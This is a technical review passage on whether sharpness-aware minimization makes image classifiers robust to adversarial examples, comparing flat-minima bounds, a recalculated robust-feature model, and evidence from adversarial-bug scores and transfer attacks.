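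Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022) tested this directly in *Why neural networks find simple solutions* by adding the squared length of each batch's weight gradient to the loss. They measured "geometric complexity", the average squared size of the gradient of a network's raw output scores with respect to its inputs. Geometric complexity fell as they strengthened the penalty. This supports the proposed mechanism, although the measure is an average over training images and the worst direction for an attack can be much steeper.

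### Flat minima and smooth functions

This argument establishes nothing at a minimum, where the loss gradient and SAM's first-order penalty are both zero. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying, 2021) avoids this problem by using curvature and the gradient of the network's *output*, which need not be zero at a minimum.

They consider a network with a single numerical output f, trained with squared loss, whose first step multiplies the input by a weight matrix W₁. They also assume that it fits all n training examples exactly. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and its eigenvalues measure curvature in different directions. When every training error is zero, the terms involving the second derivatives of f vanish, leaving

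$$\operatorname{Tr}(H) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\nabla_W f(x_i)\|^2$$

The trace Tr(H) is the sum of the eigenvalues, and a low trace means a flat minimum. Applying the gradient inequality to f at each training example gives their result:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\|W_1\|^2}{\min_i\|x_i\|^2}\,\operatorname{Tr}(H)$$

A flat minimum therefore limits the average steepness of the function at the training inputs, provided that W₁ is not too large and no input is too small.

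Ma and Ying compared the gradients of the output with respect to the weights and with respect to the input. They did this in a fully connected network trained on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, and in the convolutional network VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10. Across solutions that SGD found with different learning rates and batch sizes, the average sizes of the two gradients were strongly correlated. High learning rates and small batches tended to make both smaller. They did not train these networks with SAM.

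The result applies to SAM only if SAM lowers the trace. *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (2022) shows that, at a minimum where the loss is locally quadratic, SAM's ideal objective is the loss plus ρ²/2 times the Hessian's *largest* eigenvalue. In its experiments, raising ρ lowered this eigenvalue with both small and large batches. Under Ma and Ying's assumptions, at most n eigenvalues are nonzero, so the trace can be up to n times the largest one. With 50,000 training images, a low largest eigenvalue therefore only weakly limits the trace. Wen and colleagues' proof about the trace is a better match, but it requires a batch size of one.

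Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, derive a condition for other batch sizes, also with squared loss and a perfect fit. For a simplified version of SAM with learning rate η and batch size B, they show that a minimum can be stable only if

$$\|H\|_F^2\left(1 + \frac{\rho^2\gamma}{B}\|H\|_F^2\right) \le \frac{B}{\eta^2\gamma}$$

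Here ‖H‖_F² is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, and γ measures how closely the noise in the batch gradients aligns with the curvature. Setting ρ to zero gives the limit for SGD, which is looser than SAM's. In earlier experiments, SGD's solutions were close to their limit, which suggests that SAM's solutions are flatter than SGD's. The trace can still be as much as √n times ‖H‖_F, or 224 times for 50,000 images.

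Ma and Ying extend their result from the training inputs to nearby inputs by using the smallest weight change that has the same effect as the input change. To bound the slope at a nearby input x, they replace x with the training input and slightly alter the first-layer weights to compensate. They then assume that the gradient of f with respect to the weights does not grow too much when the weights move a short distance. This limits how far any small change to a training input, including the worst-case change, can move the output.

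However, the limit is far too loose to certify a real network. Its basic form contains the factor 2√(nw/η), where n is the number of training images, w is the number of weights and η is the learning rate. For 50,000 images, 11 million weights and a learning rate of 0.1, that factor is about 4.7 million. Higher-order versions of the theorem depend less on n and w, but they need stronger assumptions about the stability of SGD. The classifiers in the SAM experiments also differ from those in the theory because they have many outputs and use cross-entropy, which never reaches exactly zero.

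### Where the argument loosens

The exact inequality shows how much robustness SAM would provide if it kept the loss low throughout the weight radius for each image separately. Suppose that a CIFAR-10 image has a length of 28, which corresponds to typical pixel values around 0.5, and that ‖W₁‖ is 2. A weight radius of ρ = 0.4 would then cover ℓ2 attacks with budgets up to 0.4 × 28/2 = 5.6. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, AutoAttack made the SAM network misclassify nearly half of the CIFAR-10 test images at a budget of 0.13. Meeting that condition would have prevented such errors at least on the training images, so either SAM must fall well short of it or the inequality must not apply to these networks, and both are likely.

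SAM falls short partly because it uses one weight change for a whole batch. The matching Δ in the example above depends on x. It moves the output for (3, 4) by the intended amount but has no effect on the perpendicular input (4, −3). SAM looks for the weight change that most increases the average loss, which may be far from the worst change for any one image.

Averaging can also hide large gradients. Suppose two images have weight gradients of (4, 3) and (−4, 3), each of length 5. Their average is (0, 3), so SAM's first-order penalty is 3ρ, while perturbing the weights separately for each image would give an average penalty of 5ρ. If the gradients were (4, 3) and (−4, −3), the batch gradient and SAM's penalty would both be zero, even though the loss on each image would be as sensitive to the weights as before.

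Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting*, study this difference. They define sharpness in two ways, with N examples in a batch:

$$R_{\text{batch}} = \max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\ell_i(w+v)-\ell_i(w)\big], \qquad R_{\text{inst}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{\|v_i\|\le\rho}\big[\ell_i(w+v_i)-\ell_i(w)\big]$$

The per-example sharpness R_inst is always at least as large as R_batch, because each example can have its own worst perturbation. In R_inst, the maximum is inside the average, as in adversarial training. But minimizing the per-example objective would require a separate altered copy of the weights for each example, so a batch of N examples would take 2N forward and 2N backward passes, compared with two of each for SAM.

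Their method, δ-SAM, approximates this objective by giving some examples more influence over the shared perturbation. For each batch, it

1. adds the same random noise to the weights and subtracts it again, recording each example's loss at the original weights and both shifted points;
2. uses these losses to estimate how fast each example's gradient changes, and gives more weight to examples with faster changes;
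3. computes one perturbation from the reweighted loss;
4. updates the network using the ordinary, unweighted loss at the perturbed weights.

The derivation assumes that each example's Hessian is a positive multiple of the outer product of its gradient with itself, so the loss curves only along the gradient. Under this assumption, reducing the loss increase from the new shared perturbation also reduces R_inst, at least for a small step. δ-SAM took 18% more computation than SAM on average and performed better on language understanding, sentence similarity and summarization. These results show that the perturbation's form matters for ordinary performance, but they do not measure resistance to attack.

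A low average loss still limits each example's loss, because losses cannot be negative. If the average over a batch of N examples stays below τ throughout the weight radius, no example's loss can exceed Nτ there. A cross-entropy loss below about 0.69 guarantees a correct prediction, so to guarantee that every image in a batch of 128 is classified correctly, SAM would have to keep the average below 0.0054 everywhere within the radius. In practice it checks only one point, reached by one gradient step.

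The SAM step also divides the radius ρ among the layers in proportion to the length of each layer's gradient, so a first layer that accounts for 1% of the squared gradient length moves by 0.1ρ. The linear identity holds in later layers too, but there x is the output of the earlier layers and δ is the change the attack causes in that output. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, warn that the linear identity oversimplifies nonlinear networks. Their bound uses the penultimate layer and includes a limit on how much the earlier layers can amplify a change.

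The dependence on ‖W‖ also means that a small weight gradient does not guarantee a small input gradient. In a network with ReLU activations and no bias terms, multiplying the first layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every output the same, so the network is exactly as easy to fool. The first layer's weight gradient becomes ten times smaller, but the input gradient does not change. The gradient inequality still holds because ‖W₁‖ is ten times larger. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) attributes this dependence on scale to SAM's use of one radius for all parameters, and instead allows larger perturbations for larger weights.

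Ma and Ying reply that SGD does not usually find such lopsided solutions, because training tends to keep the weights of neighbouring ReLU layers balanced. In their fully connected network, the average ‖W₁‖ rose from 1.03 to 2.26 over the first 20,000 training steps, but only to 2.27 by step 50,000. Extreme rescaling is therefore less of a worry in practice, at least for networks like theirs.

Convolution is a more basic obstacle because the derivation needs a separate weight for every connection between an input value and an output value, while a convolutional layer uses the same small set of weights at every position in the image. In the usual CIFAR version of PreActResNet-18, the first layer has 1,728 weights and an image has 3,072 values, so changes to those weights cannot reproduce every possible change to the image. The gradient inequality can also fail. If two separate but identical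 patches of an image contribute opposite gradients to the shared weights, those gradients cancel and the weight gradient is zero, while the input gradient is not. Ma and Ying include convolutional networks in their framework, but this is valid only if the repeated weights are treated as independent. The correlation they found in VGG-11 therefore supports the link in convolutional networks experimentally, but does not follow from the inequality.

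### An extension to deep networks

Zhang and colleagues support their informal argument with a proof for a simple linear classifier with two kinds of feature. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, claim a correspondence that holds for deep networks with many classes and any data distribution. They match only the network's final outputs, not the output of its first layer. This avoids the difficulty with convolution because a network with 100 classes has only 100 numbers to match and millions of weights to adjust.

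Their theorem uses the Jacobians of the output, the matrices of its derivatives with respect to the input (J_x) and the weights (J_θ). To first order, an input change δ and a weight change Δ have the same effect when J_θΔ = J_xδ. As with the single layer, the smallest solution gives a bound. For every training input x and every δ no longer than γ, there is a matching weight change with

$$\|\Delta\| \;\le\; \max_{x}\left(\frac{\sigma_{\max}(J_x)}{\sigma_{\min}(J_\theta)}\right)\gamma$$

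Here σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest nonzero singular values of a matrix, which measure the most and least it stretches vectors, excluding directions it maps to zero. A second part of the theorem does the reverse, converting weight changes into input changes.

The proof treats the first-order approximation as exact. Yoo and Yoon justify this with theories of very wide networks, whose Jacobians barely change during training. But the networks in the SAM experiments have finite width, and attacks on them succeed partly by following gradients that change from step to step. The proof also needs both Jacobians to have full rank, so that a matching change always exists. Yoo and Yoon cite Sard's theorem for this, but the theorem limits only the set of output values where the rank drops, not how many inputs or weights produce them. A constant function satisfies the theorem even though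 its Jacobian is zero everywhere, so full rank has to be assumed separately.

On CIFAR-100, they measured singular values from 0.20 to 13.48 for the input Jacobian and from 4.55 to 52.56 for the weight Jacobian. By their formula, an input change of length γ needs a weight change of at most about 3γ. An ℓ2 attack of 32/255 would then correspond to a weight change of at most 0.37, just inside SAM's radius of 0.4. For converting a weight change into an input change, the factor is 263, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that these values keep the bounds from being loose.

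The theorem formally covers worst-case perturbations because it holds for every δ within the radius. But it allows a different Δ for each image and each attack, while SAM uses a shared perturbation, so the gap in the single-layer argument remains. The paper's later bound on performance under changed data does not close this gap. One of its terms measures how much the new distribution differs from the original. If the original distribution almost never produces the attacked images, this term reaches its maximum and the bound permits an error rate of 100%.

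The experiments test data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its images, and not SAM. Yoo and Yoon predicted that augmentations producing some images very close to the originals would lead to flatter minima and better robustness. On CIFAR they trained WideResNet-40-2, a wide convolutional network, with five augmentation methods. AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix gave flatter minima than standard training on all three of the paper's flatness measures, while DeepAugment and StyleAugment did not. On Tiny ImageNet, where they used ResNet18, AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix again gave flatter minima on all three measures. The table converts the reported PGD error rates into accuracies:

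| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | CIFAR-100, ℓ2 0.5 | Tiny ImageNet, ℓ2 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.3 | 22.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 42.1 |
| AugMix | 95.6 | 29.3 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 38.9 |
| RandAugment | 95.8 | 23.7 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 41.1 |
| PixMix | 95.8 | 34.8 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 36.4 |
| DeepAugment | 80.9 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 47.1 |
| StyleAugment | 90.6 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 16.5 |

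The CIFAR results under ℓ2 attack mostly fit the prediction, although RandAugment's higher clean accuracy is enough to explain its gain on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, the three methods that flattened the minimum on every measure all raised clean accuracy but reduced accuracy under attack. No method gave useful protection against the ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10, and the three flatter networks did slightly worse than the standard one.

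The ℓ2 attack on CIFAR was also weaker than its stated budget allowed. It took 20 steps of size 0.0125, so it could move at most 0.25, half that budget. It could not have reached the edge of the permitted region unless it started from a random point away from the original image.

Yoo and Yoon also trained networks on FGSM examples with a budget of 8/255. These networks were sharper than those from standard training by two of the three measures on CIFAR-10 and all three on CIFAR-100, yet they were more accurate under every PGD attack. This contradicts a simple reading of the duality, in which making a network stable to input changes should make it stable to weight changes too. However, the FGSM-trained network is a poor example of adversarial training, because its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 5.5% under seven steps of PGD at 8/255, compared with 50.0% for the PGD-trained network of Mądry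 and colleagues.

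## Robust features or fewer model-specific weaknesses

Weight-input duality could explain why SAM might make a network less sensitive to small changes in an image, but it does not explain which adversarial examples stop working. Researchers disagree about that. Zhang and colleagues argue that SAM makes a network rely more on robust features, the patterns that still predict the label after a small change to the input. Crawford and colleagues argue that SAM leaves a network's features as fragile as before but removes adversarial bugs, which are weaknesses that come from one trained network rather than from the data.

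The disagreement affects how much robustness SAM could provide. If SAM promotes robust features, it works like a mild form of adversarial training, and larger weight perturbations should keep increasing robustness. If it only removes model-specific weaknesses, the benefit should end once the attacker's perturbation budget is large enough to change the features themselves.

### A model with one robust feature

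Both accounts build on a 2019 theory by Ilyas and colleagues, who argued that images contain faint patterns that predict the label well, but a small change can erase or replace them. Networks trained only for accuracy use these non-robust features, and attackers exploit them.

Crawford and colleagues repeated one of the main experiments behind this theory on CIFAR-10. They attacked training images so that a network assigned each one to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled each image with that class. The new labels look wrong to a person, yet a new network trained only on these images classified 62.0% of ordinary test images correctly. The attack must therefore have added patterns that also predict the classes of ordinary images.

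Zhang and colleagues study a much simpler version of this situation, adapted from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and there are n + 1 inputs:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{n+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

The first input is the robust feature. It can only be +1 or −1, so a small attack cannot change it, but it indicates the wrong class with probability 1 − p. Each of the other n inputs is a non-robust feature, a noisy number whose average is a small value η in one class and −η in the other.

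With p = 0.95, η = 0.1 and n = 100, the robust feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time. A single non-robust feature is right only 54% of the time, but the sum of all 100 is right 84% of the time. The most accurate classifier therefore uses both kinds of feature. An attacker who can shift every non-robust feature by 0.1 can remove all the information they carry about the label.

The classifier is linear and predicts the sign of w·x. Zhang and colleagues measure its reliance on the robust feature by the robust feature weight:

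$$W_R = \frac{w_1}{w_2 + w_3 + \dots + w_{n+1}}$$

The best classifier gives all the non-robust features the same weight, so the proofs set each of those weights to 1 and look for the best w₁. Accuracy on clean data is then

$$u(w_1) = p\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\eta n + w_1}{\sqrt{n}}\right) + (1-p)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\eta n - w_1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The first term covers the cases where the robust feature is right, and the second covers those where it is wrong. Setting the slope of u to zero gives the result of standard training:

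$$w_1^{*} = \frac{\ln p - \ln(1-p)}{2\eta}, \qquad W_R^{*} = \frac{w_1^{*}}{n}$$

For AT with an ℓ∞ budget ε smaller than η, the worst attack moves every non-robust feature by ε towards the wrong class. This lowers their average from η to η − ε and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged, so AT multiplies the robust feature weight by η/(η − ε). In the numerical example, a budget of 0.05 doubles it. Zhang and colleagues also prove that accuracy under attack rises with W_R until W_R reaches the AT value.

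They prove that W_R is larger under SAM than under standard training, and they estimate that SAM multiplies it by 1 + (2/3)ρ² when the weight radius ρ is small.

The increase occurs because the accuracy curve is lopsided. In the numerical example, accuracy peaks at 96.0% when w₁ is 14.7. Lowering w₁ by 10 reduces accuracy to 91.8%, while raising it by 10 reduces accuracy only to 95.3%, because a classifier that relies entirely on the robust feature is still right 95% of the time. SAM selects the value of w₁ with the highest worst-case accuracy within distance ρ. This moves w₁ away from the steep side of the peak, so the classifier relies more on the robust feature.

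### Recalculating the effect of SAM

The factor 1 + (2/3)ρ² comes from an algebraic slip. The correction that follows is an independent check and not a published result, but it takes only a few lines. The slope of the accuracy curve is proportional to

$$e^{-w_1^2/2n}\left(p\,e^{-\eta w_1} - (1-p)\,e^{\eta w_1}\right)$$

In the appendix to their paper, Zhang and colleagues write the exponent as −w₁²/n, but when they integrate they write it as −w₁², omitting n, the number of non-robust features. Wei and colleagues made the same slip in the earlier workshop paper.

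At SAM's solution, accuracy must be equal at the two ends of the interval, u(w₁ − ρ) = u(w₁ + ρ), since otherwise a small move towards the better end would improve the worst case. Expanding this condition around the standard solution for small ρ gives

$$w_1^{\text{SAM}} - w_1^{*} \approx -\frac{\rho^2}{6}\,\frac{u'''(w_1^{*})}{u''(w_1^{*})}$$

The bracket in the slope is zero at w₁\*, and so is its second derivative. The ratio of derivatives is therefore twice the relative slope of the exponential factor, or −2w₁\*/n. The corrected result is

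$$w_1^{\text{SAM}} \approx w_1^{*}\left(1 + \frac{\rho^2}{3n}\right)$$

Using exp(−w₁²) instead makes the ratio −4w₁\*, which reproduces the published factor. The correction changes only the size of the effect. The inequality between SAM and standard training remains because the exponential factor still decreases as w₁ grows.

The size changes greatly. The table uses the same example as before, with a weight radius of 1 for SAM and a budget of 0.05 for both AT and the attack. Accuracies are in per cent.

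| Training | w₁ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14.7 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| SAM, published formula | 24.5 | 95.3 | 95.0 |
| SAM, corrected formula | 14.8 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| AT | 29.4 | 95.1 | 95.0 |

SAM gets nearly all of AT's benefit according to the published formula, but the corrected formula shows that it raises accuracy under attack by about 0.02 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for AT.

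The published formula also implies that a weight radius of 1.2 is enough to match adversarial training. But solving the equal-accuracy condition numerically gives a radius of about 20, which is more than the length of the classifier's weight vector after standard training (17.8).

In the corrected formula, ρ²/n is the square of the ratio between the weight radius ρ and √n, the norm of the non-robust weights. SAM has a noticeable effect in this model only when its perturbation is a substantial fraction of the size of the weights it perturbs.

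A second limitation is that the proof perturbs only w₁, whereas SAM perturbs every weight. The prediction depends only on the sign of w·x, so multiplying all the weights by ten changes no prediction but makes a perturbation of fixed length matter much less. A classifier could therefore satisfy SAM's objective by enlarging its weights, without relying more on the robust feature. The proof rules this out by fixing the other weights at 1. Real training usually limits weight growth with a penalty on large weights, but the theorem does not cover that case.

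Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not apply directly to networks with several layers. The corrected analysis shows that SAM can favour a robust feature, but it no longer suggests that the effect is large enough to explain gains of 14 to 20 percentage points on image classifiers.

### Evidence that SAM changes what networks learn

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* (Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan, 2024) gives better support for a feature-based account. It studies data with two features that both predict the label, one easy to learn and one hard. SGD tends to learn the easy feature well and neglect the hard one.

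To measure how well a network had learned each feature, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the network's final internal representation. The training data contained every combination of the two features equally often, so the probe could not use one feature as a substitute for the other. The table gives the probe's error in per cent, so lower is better. In the last two datasets, each example combines a handwritten digit with a photograph or a picture of clothing.

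| Dataset | Easy feature, SGD | Easy feature, SAM | Hard feature, SGD | Hard feature, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 10.9 | 8.7 | 20.9 | 15.1 |
| Waterbirds | 11.7 | 7.8 | 21.8 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.1 | 12.7 | 10.2 |
| FMNIST-MNIST | 5.8 | 0.3 | 11.6 | 10.5 |

SAM improved the hard feature on all four datasets, although the difference on Waterbirds is close to the variation between runs.

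Springer and colleagues traced the improvement to SAM's uphill step, using a small network that keeps the two features separate until its last layer. They applied the SAM perturbation only to that layer. The uphill step raises the loss mainly by weakening the connection to the feature that the network already uses well. SAM then computes its update at these altered weights, with two effects:

- Examples that the easy feature already classifies correctly, but the hard one does not, have more influence on the update.
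- The update makes relatively more progress on the hard feature, because its connection is now stronger compared with that of the easy feature.

Adding either effect to ordinary training improved the hard feature, and adding both matched the performance of this simplified SAM.

These experiments show that SAM can change a network's features without altering the training images. But a feature that is hard to learn need not be robust. In CIFAR-MNIST the easy feature is the digit, whose high-contrast strokes are probably more resistant to small changes than the details of a photograph. Learning both features equally well could therefore make the network easier to attack. Probes also measure how much information about a feature the representation contains, not how much the classifier relies on it. Springer and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks in these comparisons, so their results are consistent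 with the account of Zhang and colleagues but do not confirm it.

### Identifying adversarial bugs

Crawford and colleagues accept that attackers exploit non-robust features but argue that some adversarial examples work differently. A network's decision boundary may contain irregular pockets that correspond to no pattern in the data. An adversarial bug is an example that falls into such a pocket. Another network trained on the same data would have its pockets elsewhere, so a bug should seldom fool it. An attack that adds a pattern typical of cats, however, should shift most networks' predictions toward "cat".

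Their test therefore asks how an attacked image affects other networks. For each network they attack, they train four more with the same architecture and training method but different random starting weights. Averaging the four networks' output probabilities gives the ensemble's prediction, written f̃. They then compute

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{\text{src}})\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\text{average } JS \text{ between clean images of the two classes}}$$

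x_src is the original image and x_adv is the attacked one. JS is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The two classes in the denominator are the image's true class and the class the attacked network now predicts. Dividing by their usual distance adjusts for confident networks giving larger distances in general.

A score near 1 means the attack changed the ensemble's prediction about as much as replacing the image with a clean one from the other class. A score near 0 means the prediction barely changed, which Crawford and colleagues take as the sign of a bug. They expect most adversarial examples to lie on a continuum between the two.

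Two checks support the low end of the scale. Both use a method by Nakkiran to create adversarial examples that fool one network while the ensemble keeps predicting the original class.

In the first check, they relabelled these examples with the attack's target classes and trained a new network on them. The network classified only 11.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 62.0% for ordinary attacks and the 10% expected from guessing. The non-transferring examples evidently contained few predictive patterns.

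The second check applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while the non-transferring ones kept it 3.9% of the time and returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time. The non-transferring examples therefore depended on very exact pixel values.

### Attacks on networks trained with SGD, SAM and AT

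Crawford and colleagues applied this score to their ResNet50 comparison of SGD and SAM (ρ = 0.3) on CIFAR-10, and added a network trained by AT with seven-step PGD and a budget of 8/255. They trained each network for 200 epochs. The attack took 100 steps, each one tenth of the ℓ∞ budget. The last three columns give the percentage of *successful* attacks with scores below each threshold.

| Training | Attack budget | Accuracy under attack | Below 0.01 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
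|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1/255 | 66.5 | 23.1 | 51.4 | 64.3 |
| SGD | 3/255 | 3.7 | 14.3 | 32.3 | 39.6 |
| SGD | 5/255 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 14.5 |
| SGD | 8/255 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| SAM | 1/255 | 79.1 | 0.5 | 9.2 | 27.8 |
| SAM | 3/255 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 16.2 |
| SAM | 5/255 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| SAM | 8/255 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| AT | 5/255 | 78.8 | 9.0 | 29.8 | 42.8 |
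| AT | 8/255 | 61.6 | 9.0 | 26.1 | 36.6 |
| AT | 16/255 | 14.2 | 7.5 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
| AT | 32/255 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 3.5 |

At a budget of 1/255, nearly a quarter of successful attacks on the SGD network left the ensemble's prediction almost unchanged, with scores below 0.01, compared with one in 200 for the SAM network. Low scores also became rarer as the budget grew, which suggests that attackers can exploit bugs with smaller changes than they need to alter features.

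The percentages cover only successful attacks, which are less common against SAM networks, so the table does not directly show where SAM's gain comes from. Multiplying each share by the error rate under attack gives an approximate answer. The next table does this for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers on which Crawford and colleagues trained the smaller ResNet18 with ρ = 0.1. The figures are percentages of all test images and count every error as a successful attack, including the few images that the networks misclassified without an attack.

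| Dataset and budget | Score below 0.10, SGD | Score below 0.10, SAM | Higher score, SGD | Higher score, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1/255 | 21.5 | 5.8 | 12.0 | 15.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 3/255 | 38.1 | 15.0 | 58.2 | 77.5 |
| SVHN, 3/255 | 18.1 | 0.1 | 34.2 | 35.9 |
| SVHN, 5/255 | 17.7 | 0.1 | 64.8 | 70.5 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 9.9 | 0.0 | 86.1 | 91.7 |

In every row, SAM's entire gain comes from a drop in low-scoring attacks. Higher-scoring attacks became slightly more common at the smallest budgets and clearly more common at 3/255 on CIFAR-10, whereas they should have become rarer if SAM had made features more robust. The pattern is especially clear on SVHN, where bugs almost disappear and accuracy under attack at 3/255 rises from 47.7% to 64.0%.

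Crawford and colleagues also estimated how large a change must be to alter the features that each network uses. They adapted an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation. In their version, the gradients come from the ensemble, but the attack stops only when it fools the network being tested. A quirk of that one network is therefore no help in choosing the direction. The table gives the average size of the perturbation:

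| Training | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | SVHN, ℓ2 | SVHN, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.38 | 3.3/255 | 0.65 | 5.4/255 |
| SAM | 0.38 | 3.3/255 | 0.59 | 4.8/255 |
| AT | 1.61 | 13.0/255 | 1.03 | 11.5/255 |

AT makes features about four times as hard to alter on CIFAR-10 and about twice as hard on SVHN. SAM makes no difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, its average is slightly lower than SGD's, but the results vary too much between images for the difference to mean much. These results are the most direct evidence against the account of Zhang and colleagues.

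The idea that SAM removes model-specific weaknesses also fits the limited range of its benefit. On CIFAR-10, features change at an average of 3.3/255, and SAM's advantage over SGD is mostly gone by 3/255. The idea fits the results on clean accuracy too, since removing quirks that don't help classify any image should not lower it. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, any shift beyond the standard solution lowers clean accuracy, as happens with AT, but SAM usually raises it.

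To connect bugs with sharpness, Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images. The loss formed a pit around bugs, so narrow that a small random change to the pixels was enough to undo the attack. The loss around adversarial examples with high scores was about as flat as around ordinary images. The plots cover only a few examples. They also show sharpness with respect to the image, while SAM reduces sharpness with respect to the weights, so the explanation depends on the imperfect link between the two kinds of sharpness.

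A low share of bugs in the scores can also mean either that the network has few bugs or that altering its features was easier for the attacker than exploiting them. At 8/255, 36.6% of successful attacks on the AT network scored below 0.10, compared with 0.2% for the SGD network. AT is unlikely to have created so many bugs. At that budget an attacker can easily alter the SGD network's features, and PGD tends to do so.

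### Whether transfer identifies features

The scores rest on the assumption that attacks that transfer to other networks exploit features and attacks that don't are bugs. The two checks with non-transferring examples support the second half of this assumption. The claim about SAM depends on the first half, because it equates higher scores with fewer bugs. If SAM made attacks transfer better for some other reason, scores would rise even if the number of bugs stayed the same.

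Research on transfer attacks, which use adversarial examples built on one network to attack another, gives grounds for this concern. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2023) traces transfer to two properties. One is smoothness, meaning the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes slowly as the input moves. The other is how closely the two networks' input gradients point in the same direction. The paper proves a lower bound on the probability of transfer that rises with both.

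SAM improved both properties in their experiments. They built attacks on networks trained on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and tested them on other architectures. At the middle of three attack budgets, attacks built on a conventionally trained network fooled VGG16 28.7% of the time and DenseNet121 42.7% of the time, while attacks built on a SAM network fooled them 58.7% and 72.8% of the time. *Going Further* (2023) also reports that starting from a SAM network instead of an SGD one improved all nine transfer techniques it tested, by 0.4 to 35.5 percentage points.

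This affects both main results of Crawford and colleagues. Their ensemble always uses the same training method as the network under attack, so the SGD and SAM scores are measured with different ensembles. If SAM networks have more closely aligned gradients, an attack on one will disturb the others more, whatever it exploits.

The minimum perturbations have the same problem. An attack guided by the ensemble's gradients is a transfer attack, and if it is inefficient, it will overestimate the change needed to fool the target. If the overestimate is smaller for SAM networks, their features could be somewhat more robust than those of SGD networks even though the average measured perturbation is the same. The bias is unlikely to hide an increase as large as AT's fourfold one, but it could hide a modest improvement.

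The research on transfer does not clearly favour Zhang and colleagues, though. *Going Further* attributes the improvement in transfer to SAM finding "generic representations", and a network with generic representations has few quirks of its own. On that reading, attacks on SAM networks transfer better because they have fewer model-specific weaknesses to exploit. The shift in scores would then be a correct measurement rather than an artefact.

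Experiments on superposition raise a different problem for the assumption. A network is in superposition when it represents more features than its internal representation has dimensions. The features then cannot all have independent directions, so activating one partly activates others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) show in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that attackers can exploit this interference. They trained small networks to report which of several groups of inputs had the largest total. Every input, including an attacked one, has an exact correct answer in this task, and an attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one.

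When the networks had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When they had fewer, attacks succeeded, and the perturbations closely matched those predicted from the interference between features.

Stevinson and colleagues then changed how the inputs occurred together and tested attacks on networks with other random starting weights:

| Pattern of inputs in the training data | Attacks that transferred |
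|---|---|
| Independent | 5% |
| Active in pairs | 33% |
| Correlated across all classes | 98% |

The task and the source of the weakness were the same in all three cases, but the cases differed in how much the data forced the networks to arrange their features in the same way. Crawford and colleagues' test would classify nearly all the attacks in the first case as bugs and nearly all those in the third as changes to features.

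Image classifiers appear to be closer to the third case. Stevinson and colleagues measured how much the directions that vision transformers use for different classes overlap. On CIFAR-10, the patterns of overlap in networks with different random starting weights had correlations between 0.80 and 0.99. Many networks may therefore share the same accidental weakness, and an attack that exploits it would transfer without adding any pattern that predicts the new class. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also presents evidence that superposition is one cause of adversarial examples in a trained ResNet18, although the amount of superposition in that network could not be controlled directly.

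A high score is therefore weaker evidence of a feature than a low score is of a bug. "Shared weakness" and "weakness of one network" are more accurate terms for what the scores measure than "feature" and "bug". The narrower finding is that SAM mainly removes weaknesses that other networks with the same training do not share. This finding depends less on how shared weaknesses arise, but it is still open to the objection about better transfer.

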